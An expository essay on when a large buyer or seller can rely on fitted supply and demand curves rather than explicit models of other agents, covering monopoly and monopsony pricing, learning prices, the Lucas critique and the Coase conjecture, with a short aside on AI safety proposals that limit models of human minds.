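# Fitted supply and demand elasticities versus explicit models of other agents

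## The question and the terms it needs

A buyer or seller large enough to move a price has to predict how other people will respond to its trades. It can fit a curve to past data to estimate how much the price rises with each extra tonne ordered. Or it can model the other people and firms in the market, and use their aims, information and expectations to work out what they will do. Economists have long argued about when the curve is good enough. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because some safety proposals would deny a system any detailed model of human minds. A system under such a rule would have to rely mostly on fitted curves if it traded on a large scale.

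Suppose a state planner is building a rail network and needs steel, and the price in dollars per tonne is 600 plus 20 for every million tonnes it orders in a year. If it orders five million tonnes, it pays $700 a tonne, or $3.5 billion. Ordering a sixth million raises the price of every tonne to $720, so the total bill is $4.32 billion and the extra million tonnes costs $820 million. A planner that overlooked its own effect on the price would have budgeted $700 million for it.

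So the planner needs to know the 20, but it is less clear whether it needs to know anything more. The number results from the decisions of mill managers considering whether to relight a furnace, merchants keeping stock back, and other builders who postpone projects when steel is expensive. The planner may never have to think about these people. Or the 20 may be accurate only while they behave as they did when the planner measured it, and a mill owner who hears about the rail programme may hold out for a higher price.

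### Curves, rivals and best responses

A workshop that pays $700 a tonne whether it buys fifty tonnes a year or a hundred is a price-taker. The planner is a price-maker, meaning a buyer or seller whose own trades change the price it gets. The size of that change depends on elasticity, the percentage change in quantity demanded or supplied for a 1 percent change in price. At five million tonnes, paying 1 percent ($7) more per tonne gets the planner another 350,000 tonnes, or 7 percent more, so the elasticity of the supply it faces is 7.

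The planner's rule, 600 plus 20 per million tonnes, is a response function, which is a fitted curve that gives the market's reaction to the optimizer's action but not why the market reacts. The optimizer is whoever or whatever picks the action, whether an official, a firm or a program.

Sellers with competitors usually work with residual demand, which is total market demand minus what rivals supply at each price. If steel users want 100 million tonnes at $700 and the other mills supply 80 million, the remaining mill can sell 20 million. At $710, users want 98 million and the other mills supply 83 million, which leaves 15 million. Users buy 2 percent less, but the mill loses a quarter of its sales. The mill can fit its residual demand curve from its own sales records without separating what its customers did from what its competitors did. This is convenient, but it could cause problems because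 the competitors may be reacting to what the mill does.

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Suppose two mills sell slightly different grades of steel. Each mill's sales, in thousands of tonnes, are 120 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, with prices measured in dollars above the cost of production. A mill's best response, the price that maximizes its profit, is then 30 plus a quarter of its rival's price. That is 45 if its rival charges 60, and 35 if its rival charges 20. The Nash price is the price at which every seller is best-responding to the others in a single round. Here it is 40, because 30 plus a quarter of 40 is 40.

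Each mill then earns $3.2 million. If the two acted as one firm, they would charge 60 and each would earn $3.6 million. This is the monopoly price, which maximizes the joint profit of all sellers in the market. Economists call any price above the Nash price supra-competitive. But if both mills charge 60, either could make $4.05 million in a single round by dropping to 45, which would reduce the other's profit to $2.7 million.

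### Reduced form and structure

Economists call the two kinds of model reduced-form and structural, though they do not agree on how to use the terms. *What is structural estimation?*, a set of teaching slides by von Gaudecker and Zimmermann from the University of Bonn, gives the common usage. Reduced-form work estimates the size of an effect with as few assumptions as possible, while structural work estimates the parameters of a model of choice, which describe people's preferences, constraints and beliefs. An economist can use those parameters to estimate what people would do under an untried policy.

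The textbook meaning of "reduced form" is narrower. Haile (2021), in *Structural vs. Reduced Form*, starts from a competitive market with one demand relation and one supply relation, and solves the two together. With numbers, in convenient units, it goes like this. Buyers demand 200 − P + X, where P is the price and X stands for the level of building activity. Mills produce a quantity Q up to the point where the price equals Q + Z, where Z is the cost of ore. Solving for the two outcomes gives

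P = 100 + X/2 + Z/2 and Q = 100 + X/2 − Z/2.

These two equations are the reduced form. The outcomes stand on the left, and everything on the right comes from outside the market.

A forecaster who has only the price equation can still predict that a $10 rise in the price of ore will raise the price of steel by $5. Haile accepts such forecasts as long as the change under study doesn't alter the mapping from outside causes to outcomes. A merger of all the mills does alter it. The merged firm holds back output to keep the price up, so the same $10 rise in ore raises the price of steel by only $3.33. To compute this figure, the forecaster needs more than the old equation: the demand relation, the cost relation and the assumption that the merged firm maximizes profit.

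The example also shows why fitting even a simple curve takes care. When building activity goes up by 10, price and quantity both go up by 5, and anyone who plots one against the other will conclude that higher prices make people buy more steel. When the cost of ore goes up by 10, price rises by 5 and quantity falls by 5, and the points trace out the demand curve. Haile describes a researcher who makes this mistake, adds control variables, gets the same answer and calls it robust. Readers can tell that the answer is wrong only because they already have a model in which supply and demand are separate. The steel planner could make a similar mistake. If it tends to place its big orders in slumps, when other buyers are absent and steel is cheap, it will fit a curve that is too flat and underestimate its own effect on the price.

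Haile's main complaint is about language. He says economists apply "reduced form" to purely descriptive work, to simple structural models, and to equations that an author treats as causal but would rather not justify. He lists "reduced-form demand model" among the misuses. He considers a demand curve structural because anyone who estimates one is trying to measure a feature of the world that should stay the same when a price or a policy changes. A structural model need not be complicated or cover every mechanism.

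Haile is probably right about the words, but his distinction is awkward for the planner's problem, because a demand curve can be structural by his test and still contain nobody's goals or beliefs. The planner needs to distinguish models that include the decisions behind the data from models that don't. The looser sense of "reduced-form" is therefore more useful here. In that sense, a reduced-form model describes how outcomes vary with actions in past data, without the decisions that produced them. A fitted demand curve then counts as reduced-form, even if it is structural by Haile's test. The opposite is an explicit agent model, which derives others' behaviour from their goals, information, beliefs or learning rules. Haile's test for when a reduced form can answer a "what if" question still applies, which is whether the fitted relation stays the same when the optimizer does something new.

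### Why one rival looks harder than a crowd

In *Causation and Specification in Economic Theory and Econometrics* (1969), written for a philosophy journal, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology econometrician Franklin Fisher gave an early and unusually plain account of where that test might fail. He begins with the consumer and the small competitive firm, which both take prices as given and decide what to buy or make. A monopolist cannot take prices as given, but Fisher sees no great difficulty there, because the monopolist takes the demand schedule as given and chooses price and output together. In each case the market supplies a stimulus and the decision-maker responds to it.

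Oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, does not fit this pattern. What firm A should do depends on what it thinks B will do, which depends on what B thinks A will do, and so on without end. In the example of the two mills, if A expects B to charge 60, A charges 45. If B anticipates that, B charges 41.25. If A anticipates that in turn, A charges about 40.31, and each further round of anticipation brings the price closer to 40.

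The regress stops in this example, but Fisher did not think solutions of this kind settled the problem. He points out that the rivals in an economist's model often hold beliefs about each other that a little experimenting would refute. Even where the beliefs survive, B has no reason to behave as A expects unless A keeps acting on that expectation. Each mill charges 40 because it expects the other to, and nothing else supports that expectation. With these demand curves, 40 and 40 is the only pair of prices that supports itself this way in a single round. If the mills compete every month, many pairs do, including one in which both charge 60 because each expects the other to retaliate against a cut. Mathematics alone does not determine which pair the mills will charge. Fisher called the pure problem unresolved and thought it would probably have to stay so.

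Bargaining between two parties has the same difficulty in a purer form. Suppose the planner can buy from only one mill, and the mill has no other customer. The mill would accept anything above $500 a tonne, and the planner would pay up to $900. The economist Thomas Schelling notes in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that every price in such a range is better for both sides than no deal. At any of these prices, at least one side would have conceded more rather than lose the deal, and the other side knows it. Each is guided by what it expects the other to accept, so "expectations become compounded". The planner cannot look up a supply curve for the mill, because the price at which the mill will settle depends on what it believes about the planner.

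The workshop buying fifty tonnes, by contrast, looks at the price and decides whether to buy. It has no reason to work out what a monopoly mill intends, because its order is too small for the mill to notice. The combined demand curve of thousands of such buyers therefore stays where it is when the mill changes its strategy. The supply curve facing a monopsonist, a single buyer with many small sellers, is stable for the same reason. This is why monopoly and monopsony look like easy cases for a fitted curve. But when the optimizer faces one rival or one bargaining partner, a change in its conduct can change what the other side believes, and the curve then shifts just as the optimizer starts to rely on it.

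Fisher went further and held that the stimulus-and-response picture failed only for oligopoly. He thought economists could add expectations, uncertainty or advertising to the other cases and the decision-maker would still be reacting to information from the market. This was optimistic, because people in a crowded market may also anticipate what a large trader or a government will do next, a point now known as the Lucas critique. Fisher did acknowledge another gap. When demand falls short of supply, somebody has to cut a price first, and economists had no good account of who does it or by how much. They described how the market adjusts but not what individuals do. This is embarrassing for a theorist, but it need not trouble a planner who only wants to know the price, since a curve can forecast well even if nobody can explain it.

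### Three meanings of "safe"

Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that do not model minds in detail. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a system with an accurate psychological model of people could easily become one that manipulates them. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI restricted to an approved class of simple models of minds. The restriction is meant partly to prevent manipulation and partly to keep the AI from simulating a person in enough detail for the simulation itself to be sentient.

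A trading system that used only curves would seem to fit this wish, but "safe" could mean several things. One is mind-model safety, which means the system holds no model of people or other AIs detailed enough to manipulate them. The planner's response function easily meets this standard because it is only two numbers. A program would fail if it had worked out which mill's sales director was desperate to meet a quarterly target and how that director reacts to a deadline. The standard limits the amount of detail and doesn't rule out every model of people, since any demand curve is one in a thin sense.

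Market safety is a separate requirement that the system's actions neither manipulate prices nor hold them above the competitive level. The natural benchmark for that level is the Nash price among rival sellers and, for a lone seller, the price that would prevail if many price-taking firms supplied the market. A monopolist can fail this standard using only a demand curve and a figure for its costs, which are enough to find the monopoly price. Conversely, a program that buys fifty tonnes of steel a year does no harm to the steel price, even if it has a detailed psychological model of every mill manager in the country.

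Both of these describe a system as it is on a given day. Durability of the restriction is whether the system stays limited to curves over time, or instead learns something richer or is replaced by it. Learning is harder to see, since a flexible program trained to predict prices might come to represent the people who set them without anyone asking for it. Replacement needs only an owner who wants better results. If the planner's curve misses how one large mill reacts, and the planner therefore pays $20 a tonne too much on five million tonnes a year, the error costs $100 million a year. The planner's owner could compare that with the price of a system that models the mill's managers.

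## One seller or one buyer facing a crowd

A fitted supply or demand curve is most likely to work when one large firm deals with thousands of customers or suppliers, each too small to study the firm's plans. If the curve isn't good enough in this setting, it probably won't be in others.

### The monopolist's price

Suppose a monopolist sells q units at price p, and each extra unit costs c to make (its marginal cost). If it raises the price by a dollar, it earns an extra dollar on each unit it still sells, or about q dollars in all. It also loses some sales, and with each of them a margin of p − c. If e is the elasticity of demand, written as a positive number, the lost sales come to e × q/p. At the best price the gain equals the loss:

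q = (p − c) × e × q/p, which rearranges to p = c × e/(e − 1).

With an elasticity of 3 the monopolist charges one and a half times its cost, and with an elasticity of 2 it charges double. The formula gives no price when the elasticity is 1 or less, because the monopolist could then charge more, take in at least as much money and make fewer units.

A monopolist with a demand curve of q = 100 − p and a cost of 20 per unit earns a profit of (p − 20) × (100 − p). Profit is highest at a price of 60, where the monopolist sells 40 units and earns 1,600. The elasticity at that point is 60/40, or 1.5, and the markup formula, cost × elasticity/(elasticity − 1), gives the same price of 20 × 1.5/0.5 = 60.

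Mistakes about the elasticity can be expensive. A monopolist that believes the elasticity is 2 charges 40 and earns 1,200, a quarter less than it could. One that believes it is 1.4 charges 70 and earns 1,500. But the formula's price is very sensitive to the elasticity when e is close to 1, so a belief of 1.25, only slightly further off, leads to a price of 100, at which nobody buys.

Even a correct elasticity can mislead a seller, because elasticity changes along the demand curve. At a price of 61, close to the best price of 60, the true elasticity is about 1.56. A seller that puts this number into the formula moves to about 55, where the elasticity is 1.24. Applying the formula again takes the price to about 102, where nobody buys. A seller that measures the same sales and slope but assumes the curve is a straight line, which is true here, goes directly to 60. It is harder to say how well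 this assumption works when the real curve bends.

### Learning the curve while selling

A firm launching a new product may have no demand curve. In *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information*, Eren and Maglaras (2008) studied a monopolist that knows only the lowest and highest amounts a customer might pay. They looked for the pricing plan that guarantees the largest share of a fully informed seller's revenue. If every customer values the product at either $50 or $100, the best plan is to charge $100 for the first third of the season and $50 for the rest. This guarantees two-thirds of the informed seller's revenue, provided that buyers do not wait for the price to fall. The guaranteed share shrinks as the range widens. By their formula, it is about 30 percent when the highest valuation is ten times the lowest and the seller can use any price in between. Eren and Maglaras found that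 observing demand at even a few prices improves the results considerably.

The seller usually learns more by alternating between estimation and optimization. It charges its current best guess for a while, then a slightly different price for the same length of time. It then fits a straight line to the sales and takes the best price for that line as its next guess. If the line is α − βp and production costs nothing, the best price is the one that maximizes revenue, α/(2β).

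Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, asked how much revenue this procedure loses when the true demand curve is not a line. In one of their examples, sales fall exponentially with price, as exp(−0.5p), so the best price is 2. Suppose the seller starts at 4.5, uses very small test steps, and sees no random variation in sales. Its next guesses are 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16, each half as far from 2 as the one before. The line it ends up with is still badly wrong at other prices. For example, it predicts no sales at a price of 4, where the seller would keep more than a third of the sales it makes at 2.

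The procedure works because the condition for the best price depends only on the height and slope of the demand curve at that price. A line fitted to two neighbouring prices has nearly the right height and slope there, whatever the curve's shape elsewhere. If the guesses converge, they converge to a price that is best for the line tangent to the true curve at that price, so it also satisfies the condition for the true curve. Besbes and Zeevi also show that each round moves the price in the direction that raises true revenue, although the seller believes it is only refining a model of demand.

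They proved that the guesses converge on the best price from any starting point, under several conditions. Demand must fall smoothly as the price rises, and revenue must have a single peak inside the range of prices the seller allows itself. The demand curve must not bend too sharply, meaning that half of demand times the size of its second derivative must be less than the square of its slope. Exponential curves always meet this condition, and S-shaped logit curves meet it while fewer than three-quarters of potential customers are buying. The test steps must shrink over time, but slowly enough for the seller to tell their effect apart from random variation in sales.

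With suitable settings, the total revenue lost over T periods grows no faster than √T × (log T)². That is close to the best possible, since earlier work had shown that no method can guarantee losses that grow more slowly than √T, even if the seller knows the true curve is a line. Losses can be large early on even if they grow slowly in the long run, so the simulations are a useful check. Besbes and Zeevi drew 500 random demand curves from each of three families and ran the linear seller on each curve for 1,000 periods. With moderate noise, it earned 91 to 95 percent of the maximum revenue on linear curves, 95 to 97 percent on exponential curves and 92 to 96 percent on logit curves, depending on the size of the test steps. With twice the noise, the results on logit curves ranged from 80 to 96 percent, so the choice of test step mattered more.

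The "sufficiency" in their title depends on the model having two adjustable numbers. If the seller in the exponential example fixes the height of the line at a price of zero, even at its true value, and estimates only the slope, its price settles at about 1.39 and it permanently loses 6 percent of its revenue. On other demand curves, the price of a seller who adjusts only one number can swing back and forth forever. Besbes and Zeevi point out that such a seller might conclude that its customers keep changing, when its own model is causing the swings.

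Prices also have to keep varying near the best price, since sales at a single price are compatible with any slope. Old data from distant prices can make the fit worse there. When Besbes and Zeevi started the seller at 4.5 and had it fit one line to its whole sales history, its price was still clustered around 2.75 after 10,000 periods because the early observations kept distorting the fit. Pooling old and new data isn't always this harmful, since the sellers in the 500-curve simulations also did so and started from a price of 1.

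A lone seller that can run many small trials near its current price doesn't need to explain why its customers buy, and can even be wrong about the shape of the demand curve. The proof also assumes that demand depends only on today's price and does not drift, which excludes rival sellers adjusting their prices at the same time. A planner that places a few huge steel orders in a decade cannot run thousands of trials, so it will have to trust its curve over a much wider range.

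### The buyer's version of the rule

Like the steel planner ordering its sixth million tonnes, a dominant buyer that buys more pays a higher price on everything it buys. Suppose it buys Q tonnes at price P, and e is now the elasticity of supply. One more tonne raises the price by P/(e × Q). Spread over Q tonnes, this adds P/e to the bill. The marginal outlay, meaning the amount that the last unit adds to the total bill, is therefore

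P × (1 + 1/e).

The buyer should stop buying when the marginal outlay reaches the value of the last unit. If the supply elasticity e is 4, the last unit adds 25 percent more than its price to the buyer's total outlay, because buying it raises the price of every unit. Unlike the monopolist's formula, the buyer's formula has a solution for any positive elasticity.

The steel planner's curve sets the price at $600 a tonne plus $20 for every million tonnes ordered. At ten million tonnes, the price is $800, the elasticity has fallen to 4, and the last tonne adds $1,000 to the bill. Suppose the planner builds its most valuable lines first, so that an additional tonne is worth $1,200 at the start and $20 less with every million tonnes ordered. At ten million tonnes, the next tonne is worth $1,000, so the planner should stop there.

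A planner that ignores its own effect on the price keeps ordering steel as long as another tonne is worth more than its price. It stops at 15 million tonnes, where the price and the value of another tonne are both $900. It has paid $13.5 billion for steel worth $15.75 billion, a net benefit of $2.25 billion. If it had stopped at 10 million tonnes, it would have paid $8 billion for steel worth $11 billion, a net benefit of $3 billion, so ordering the extra 5 million tonnes reduced its net benefit by a quarter.

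Whether this is a mistake depends on whose gains are counted. If the supply curve reflects what it costs the mills to produce steel, the larger order leaves their owners with $2.25 billion above cost and the smaller one leaves them with $1 billion. By placing the smaller order, the planner gains $750 million and the mills lose $1.25 billion. A private buyer would still hold back, but a state might prefer the larger order because the mills' profits are also part of national income. An optimizer given the curve and told to maximize its own benefit will hold back without needing to know who runs the mills.

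### How much power employers have

Economists have measured buying power mostly in labour markets, where the large buyer is an employer and the price is a wage. Under the rule above, the employer pays e/(1 + e) of what the last worker adds to its revenue. That share is 80 percent at an elasticity of 4 and two-thirds at an elasticity of 2.

In *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the field, Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026) describe the ideal way to measure the elasticity of labor supply to a single employer. The employer assigns wages at random and compares how many people take the job, or stay in it, at each wage. They also explain that the elasticity does not show why workers put up with low pay. Workers may have few other employers to choose from, like something about the job that no rival offers, or not have heard of anything better. All of these lower the elasticity, and an employer that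 only wants to set a wage does not need to separate them.

Employers have this power even on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and can switch between tasks in seconds. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity there in two ways. They used machine learning on a large collection of posted tasks to isolate differences in pay unrelated to the nature of the work. They also reanalysed five experiments that had set pay at random. In a design that Caldwell and colleagues describe, workers who had finished a first task were offered a random rate between 5 and 15 cents an image to tag more images. Higher offers persuaded only a few more people to continue. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that doubling the pay would attract only about 7 percent more workers.

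Taken literally, an elasticity of 0.1 means that the employer should pay one-eleventh of what the work is worth. Acting on this would be rash, because the offer would be far below any rate in that trial. An employer that values a tagged image at 10 cents would have to offer less than a cent, and the trial provides no evidence of how many workers would refuse. The estimate also describes how workers respond to a single offer, and a reputation for bad pay might take longer to deter them. Stanton and Thomas studied online platforms for short-term remote work and found that workers charge well above their own costs. Job seekers far outnumber jobs, but competition is limited because workers differ and employers find it hard to search among them. Online workers may therefore have some pricing power of their own, which a supply curve alone would not reveal.

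Most other estimates are higher. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies from many countries and industries. The median elasticity was 1.9, the mean was 3.0, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 1.2 and 3.7. At the median, another worker costs the employer about 53 percent more than the wage, and the rule sets the wage at 66 percent of what the worker adds. Actual wages may be higher, because minimum wages, fairness norms or the wish to motivate staff can stop an employer from using all its power.

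The estimates also vary with the method. The median is 2.1 for the seven experimental studies and 3.9 for nine studies that look at what happens when demand for a firm's products changes. Caldwell and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. A firm that wins a big contract may advertise more jobs and improve conditions as well as raise pay, so some of the workers counted as responding to the wage came for other reasons. An employer that used the higher figure and raised only the wage would attract fewer people than it expected.

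Elasticity also depends on how long people have to respond. Caldwell and colleagues cite work by Bassier and Manning, who found a short-run elasticity of between 1 and 2 and a long-run one of between 4 and 6, because people take time to change jobs. An employer that cuts pay and sees few departures in the first month could badly underestimate how many people will eventually leave. A curve fitted to short trials describes short-run responses accurately, but an employer that means to keep the lower wage for years needs data that cover years, and by then other employers may have responded too.

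### When a few employers share the market

Caldwell and colleagues also report an experiment in which Uber drivers who could drive for its competitor Lyft responded much more strongly to changes in pay. A fitted labor supply curve can account for this because it is still a fact about workers, but problems arise when the competitor changes its own pay in response.

Local labour markets in the United States are often like this, even though they look crowded. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2022), in *Labor Market Power*, defined a market as one industry in one commuting area and found that the average market has more than 100 firms, but a few of them pay most of the wages. When larger markets are given more weight, the typical market is as concentrated as one with nine equal employers. Economists call a market with a few large buyers an oligopsony.

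Employers sometimes react when a rival raises pay. After a 1990 law raised nurses' pay at some hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, other hospitals nearby raised theirs by about 0.13 percent for every 1 percent increase. If each employer were one of a very large number, this figure would be close to zero. Berger and colleagues recreated the episode in a model in which each employer best-responds to the others and got 0.11. They had not used the hospital data to build the model, so the close match is fairly good evidence for it. But in a study that Caldwell and colleagues cite, large retailers that voluntarily raised their minimum wages seem to have had no such effect on other local firms. How strongly rivals react probably differs a good deal between markets.

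When rivals do react, wage and employment records no longer show the workers' response alone. Berger and colleagues estimate that workers move easily between employers in the same market, with an elasticity of 10.85, and much less easily between markets, with an elasticity of 0.42. For an employer that pays a share s of the local wage bill, the elasticity with rivals' staff numbers held fixed is

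1 / [(1 − s)/10.85 + s/0.42].

A tiny employer faces an elasticity of 10.85 because it can hire people from other employers in its market, while an employer that is alone in its market faces 0.42 because anyone new has to come from outside the market. One of five equal employers, with s at 0.2, faces 1.8.

Suppose this employer wins a new customer and increases its staff by 10 percent. If the other four kept their staff unchanged, total employment in the market would rise by 2 percent. Some of the new staff would have to come from other markets, and the employer would have to pay about 5.5 percent more. An economist who divided 10 by 5.5 would get the correct elasticity, 1.8.

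But the first employer's hiring has made workers more expensive for everyone, so each of the other four now does best by employing slightly fewer people. If each cuts its staff by 1.9 percent, total employment rises by only about 0.5 percent, and the first employer can fill many of its new jobs with people its rivals have let go. It then has to raise its wage by only 2 percent. The economist divides 10 by 2 and gets an elasticity of 5.

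An elasticity of 5 suggests that the employer pays its workers 83 percent of what they add to its revenue. In this model it pays about 65 percent, because each employer chooses its staff taking the others' numbers as given, so the elasticity that determines the wage is 1.8. The economist has mistaken the effect of rivals cutting back their hiring for workers' responsiveness to pay, and so underestimates the employer's power. When Berger and colleagues simulated thousands of changes of this kind, each affecting a single firm, the elasticity was overestimated by up to nearly 200 percent for firms with 10 to 30 percent of the local wage bill. The overestimate vanished for very small firms, which rivals don't react to, and for firms that had no local rivals.

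The error is in the opposite direction if the same event hits several large employers. Suppose two of the four rivals also expand by 10 percent while the other two don't change in size. Total employment now rises by 6 percent, wages rise by nearly 15 percent, and the measured elasticity is only about 0.7. Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern using changes in state corporate taxes, which affect many large firms at once. They measured an elasticity of 1.2 for small firms in the year of the tax change and 2.1 a year later. According to their model, the true figure for the smallest firms was about 10. An economist who relied on the measured numbers would conclude that these firms paid 65 percent of what a worker adds, compared with 92 percent in the model.

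Whether an estimate is too high also depends on what the economist holds constant. Berger and colleagues hold the rivals' staff numbers fixed. Caldwell and colleagues hold the rivals' wages fixed, and they suspect that most employers compete by setting wages. In the example of the five employers, the four rivals pay about 0.9 percent more, even though they employ fewer people. If they had kept their wages the same, each 1 percent rise in the first employer's wage would have increased its staff by almost 9 percent. The measured value of 5 is therefore too high if the rivals' staff numbers are held fixed, and too low if their wages are.

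For an employer that wants only to predict the effect of its own next expansion, 5 may be the most useful number. It already includes the rivals' responses, as a firm's residual demand curve does, and the employer can learn it by expanding a little and watching what happens. It works as long as the rivals react as they did before and the employer is again the only one expanding. But an estimate can mislead when it is applied to a different situation. A steel planner that fitted its supply curve during a construction boom, when other large buyers were also ordering more, would overestimate how much the price rises when it alone orders more, and so would order too little. To correct the estimate, it would need to know how much of the price rise came from the other buyers and how they will respond when it changes its own orders. It can't get either from the curve. Berger and colleagues could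 make the equivalent correction for wages only because they had an explicit model of the firms, in which each one chooses how many workers to hire to maximize profit given what the others do.

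## Buyers who anticipate the price-setter's next move

A lone seller can find its best price by refitting a straight line to its sales, as Besbes and Zeevi proved, but only if demand depends on today's price alone. Demand for durable goods may not meet that condition. Someone who wants a dishwasher and expects a sale next month can wait, so today's sales depend partly on the price buyers expect later.

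### Waiting for the price cut

Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, described how buyers' foresight hurts a monopolist that sells a durable good. Once it has sold the good at the monopoly price, the remaining customers would pay less than that price but more than the good costs to make. The seller gains by cutting the price for them, and later by cutting it again. If buyers expect these cuts, few will pay the first price.

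Two selling periods are enough to show the effect. Suppose buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the good costs nothing to make. Buyers and seller share a discount factor of 0.9, so a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. The static demand curve is 1 − p, so the monopoly rule gives a price of 0.5. At that price, half the buyers should buy and the seller should earn 0.25.

Let v be the valuation of a buyer who is indifferent between buying at once and waiting. Everyone with a higher valuation buys in the first period. The remaining buyers have valuations from 0 to v, so the seller's best second price is v/2. A buyer with valuation v gains v − p by buying at once and 0.9 × (v − v/2), or 0.45v, by waiting. These are equal when p = 0.55v. At a first price of 0.5, v is about 0.91, so only 9 percent of buyers buy in the first period.

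The curve overestimates first-period sales more than fivefold, but the mistake costs the seller less than 1 percent of its profit. In the second period the seller cuts the price to about 0.45 and sells to another 45 percent of buyers, earning 0.231 in total when second-period money is counted at 90 percent. The best plan for a seller that cannot commit in advance starts at a price of 0.465 and earns 0.233. Being able to commit would raise profit more than a better forecast would, since a seller that could bind itself never to charge less than 0.5 would earn 0.25. In *Monopoly*, lecture slides from 2022, Ellison solves a version without discounting in which the buyer uses the good in both periods. In that version, the lack of commitment costs the seller 10 percent of its profit.

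These losses are small partly because the seller checks its sales before it sets the second price. A seller that trusted its static curve would assume everyone with a valuation above 0.5 had already bought, and would cut the price to 0.25. If buyers expected that, even those with the highest valuations would wait, and the seller would earn only about 0.17.

The seller also benefits from having only two periods. If it could keep cutting the price forever, with the same discount factor between periods, it would open at about 0.24 and earn 0.12. If it could also change the price ten times as often, it would open at about 0.09 and earn less than 0.05. The Coase conjecture is that as the time between price changes approaches zero, the price falls to cost "in the twinkling of an eye", as Coase put it.

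Ellison lists several ways for the seller to avoid this problem. It can rent the good instead of selling it, promise early customers the benefit of any later price cut, limit its own capacity to produce, or build a reputation for holding its price. A seller that knows only its past sales at each price cannot work out what any of these would be worth.

### When the policy itself changes

A seller could still have predicted the 9 percent correctly from a fitted curve. If it had launched many similar products and always cut the price afterwards, it would have seen first-period sales of 1 − p/0.55 at a price of p, which is 27 percent at 0.4 and 9 percent at 0.5. It would not need to know why buyers wait. But if the seller then guaranteed never to cut the price, sales at 0.5 would jump to 50 percent, even though nobody's valuation had changed.

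In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak gave a rule for telling these situations apart. What a decision-maker needs to know depends on the decision. The relation in the data is enough if the relevant conditions will stay the same or have already varied in the data. If those conditions are about to change in a way the data do not cover, the decision-maker needs to know something about the structure behind that relation.

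Marschak's example was a monopolist that pays a tax. The monopolist in the previous section, with demand of 100 − p and a cost of 20 per unit, can find its best output of 40 from a record of its profits at different outputs, without estimating demand and cost separately. If the government introduces a tax of 20 per unit, the best output falls to 30. A firm that relies on the old record will keep making 40 and earn 800 instead of 900. But because the firm knows how the tax enters its profit, it can correct the record by subtracting 20 per unit from each recorded profit.

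Predicting the tax revenue is harder for the government. If it has changed the tax many times, it can plot output against the tax rate. If it has never taxed the firm, it needs the demand curve, the firm's cost and an assumption about what the firm is trying to achieve.

Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) applied this kind of reasoning to the large statistical models that governments used to choose economic policy. The equations in those models summarise people's decisions about how much to spend, invest or charge. People base these decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

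Household spending was his easiest example. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend 90 percent of the income they expect in the long run and ignore temporary ups and downs. If lasting differences make up three-quarters of the variation in pay, a line fitted to spending against pay has a slope of about 68 cents per dollar. A government that used this figure to predict the effect of random one-off bonuses would be wrong, because people spend none of a temporary bonus. If the bonuses triple the temporary variation in pay, the slope falls to 45 cents per dollar, even though people are following the same rule as before.

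Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run. Forecasters kept refitting them and adjusted the constants after a run of errors, so the forecasts kept up as people slowly changed their behaviour. He argued that a model could have small short-run errors and still be useless for judging an untried policy. A seller whose demand curve has been accurate for years therefore has good evidence about next month's demand under the same pricing policy, but much less about demand under a new one.

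Lucas's critique encouraged economists to build explicit models around things that should stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, called the record of such models mixed at best and said that economic data had yielded few stable parameters. Rust (2014), in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, traces Lucas's argument back to Marschak and earlier writers, and doubts whether any parameter is truly immune to policy.

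Rust describes one good test. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of schooling and fertility to Mexican families who had not been offered a subsidy for sending their children to school, and it predicted the subsidy's effect on other families reasonably well. They could not have made this prediction by fitting a curve relating attendance to the subsidy, because none of the families in their data had received the subsidy.

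### A repeat customer who misleads the seller

Buyers in a crowd may wait for the price to fall, but a single buyer who returns many times can cause it to fall. This can happen in online advertising, where automated exchanges sell the space on a web page as each visitor arrives. Often only one advertiser bids, so it pays the seller's minimum price, and the same advertiser may want thousands of spaces a day.

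A seller might use a no-regret algorithm, a learning program that eventually earns about as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the buyer's actual responses. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) explain why this guarantee does little to protect the seller. Suppose an advertiser values each space at $1 but refuses to pay more than 10 cents. Higher prices sell nothing, so the program settles near 10 cents, and it does so sooner if it learns faster. The guarantee holds and the program's estimate of demand fits the data perfectly, but the seller gives up about 90 cents on every sale.

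Amin and colleagues compared the seller's revenue with what it would earn at the best fixed price from a truthful buyer, one who accepts any price below its valuation. They assumed that the buyer knows the seller's program and responds in whatever way is best for itself. The seller's shortfall depends on the buyer's patience, which they measured by adding up the weights the buyer gives to each round. If a buyer discounts by 10 percent a round, the weights add up to at most 10, however long the game lasts. For a perfectly patient buyer, they add up to the number of rounds.

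With valuations on a scale from 0 to 1, every pricing program provably loses at least one-twelfth of this total to some buyer. Over a million rounds, the minimum loss is more than 83,000 against a perfectly patient buyer and less than 1 against the impatient one. The seller cannot avoid this loss by collecting better data. If it sets prices at random regardless of the buyer's answers, the buyer has no reason to lie and the seller soon learns the valuations. But a patient buyer who knows that the seller will later use the answers to set prices has a reason to lie from the start.

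Simple pricing programs can do well against impatient buyers. One starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and never raises it. Suppose a seller uses it for a million rounds against a buyer who values each item at 0.5 and discounts by 10 percent per round. By the paper's formula, the seller loses at most about 4 percent of the possible revenue. Another program tries each price for a while and then keeps the one that earned most. The trials are long enough that a buyer who lies has to give up many purchases it wants.

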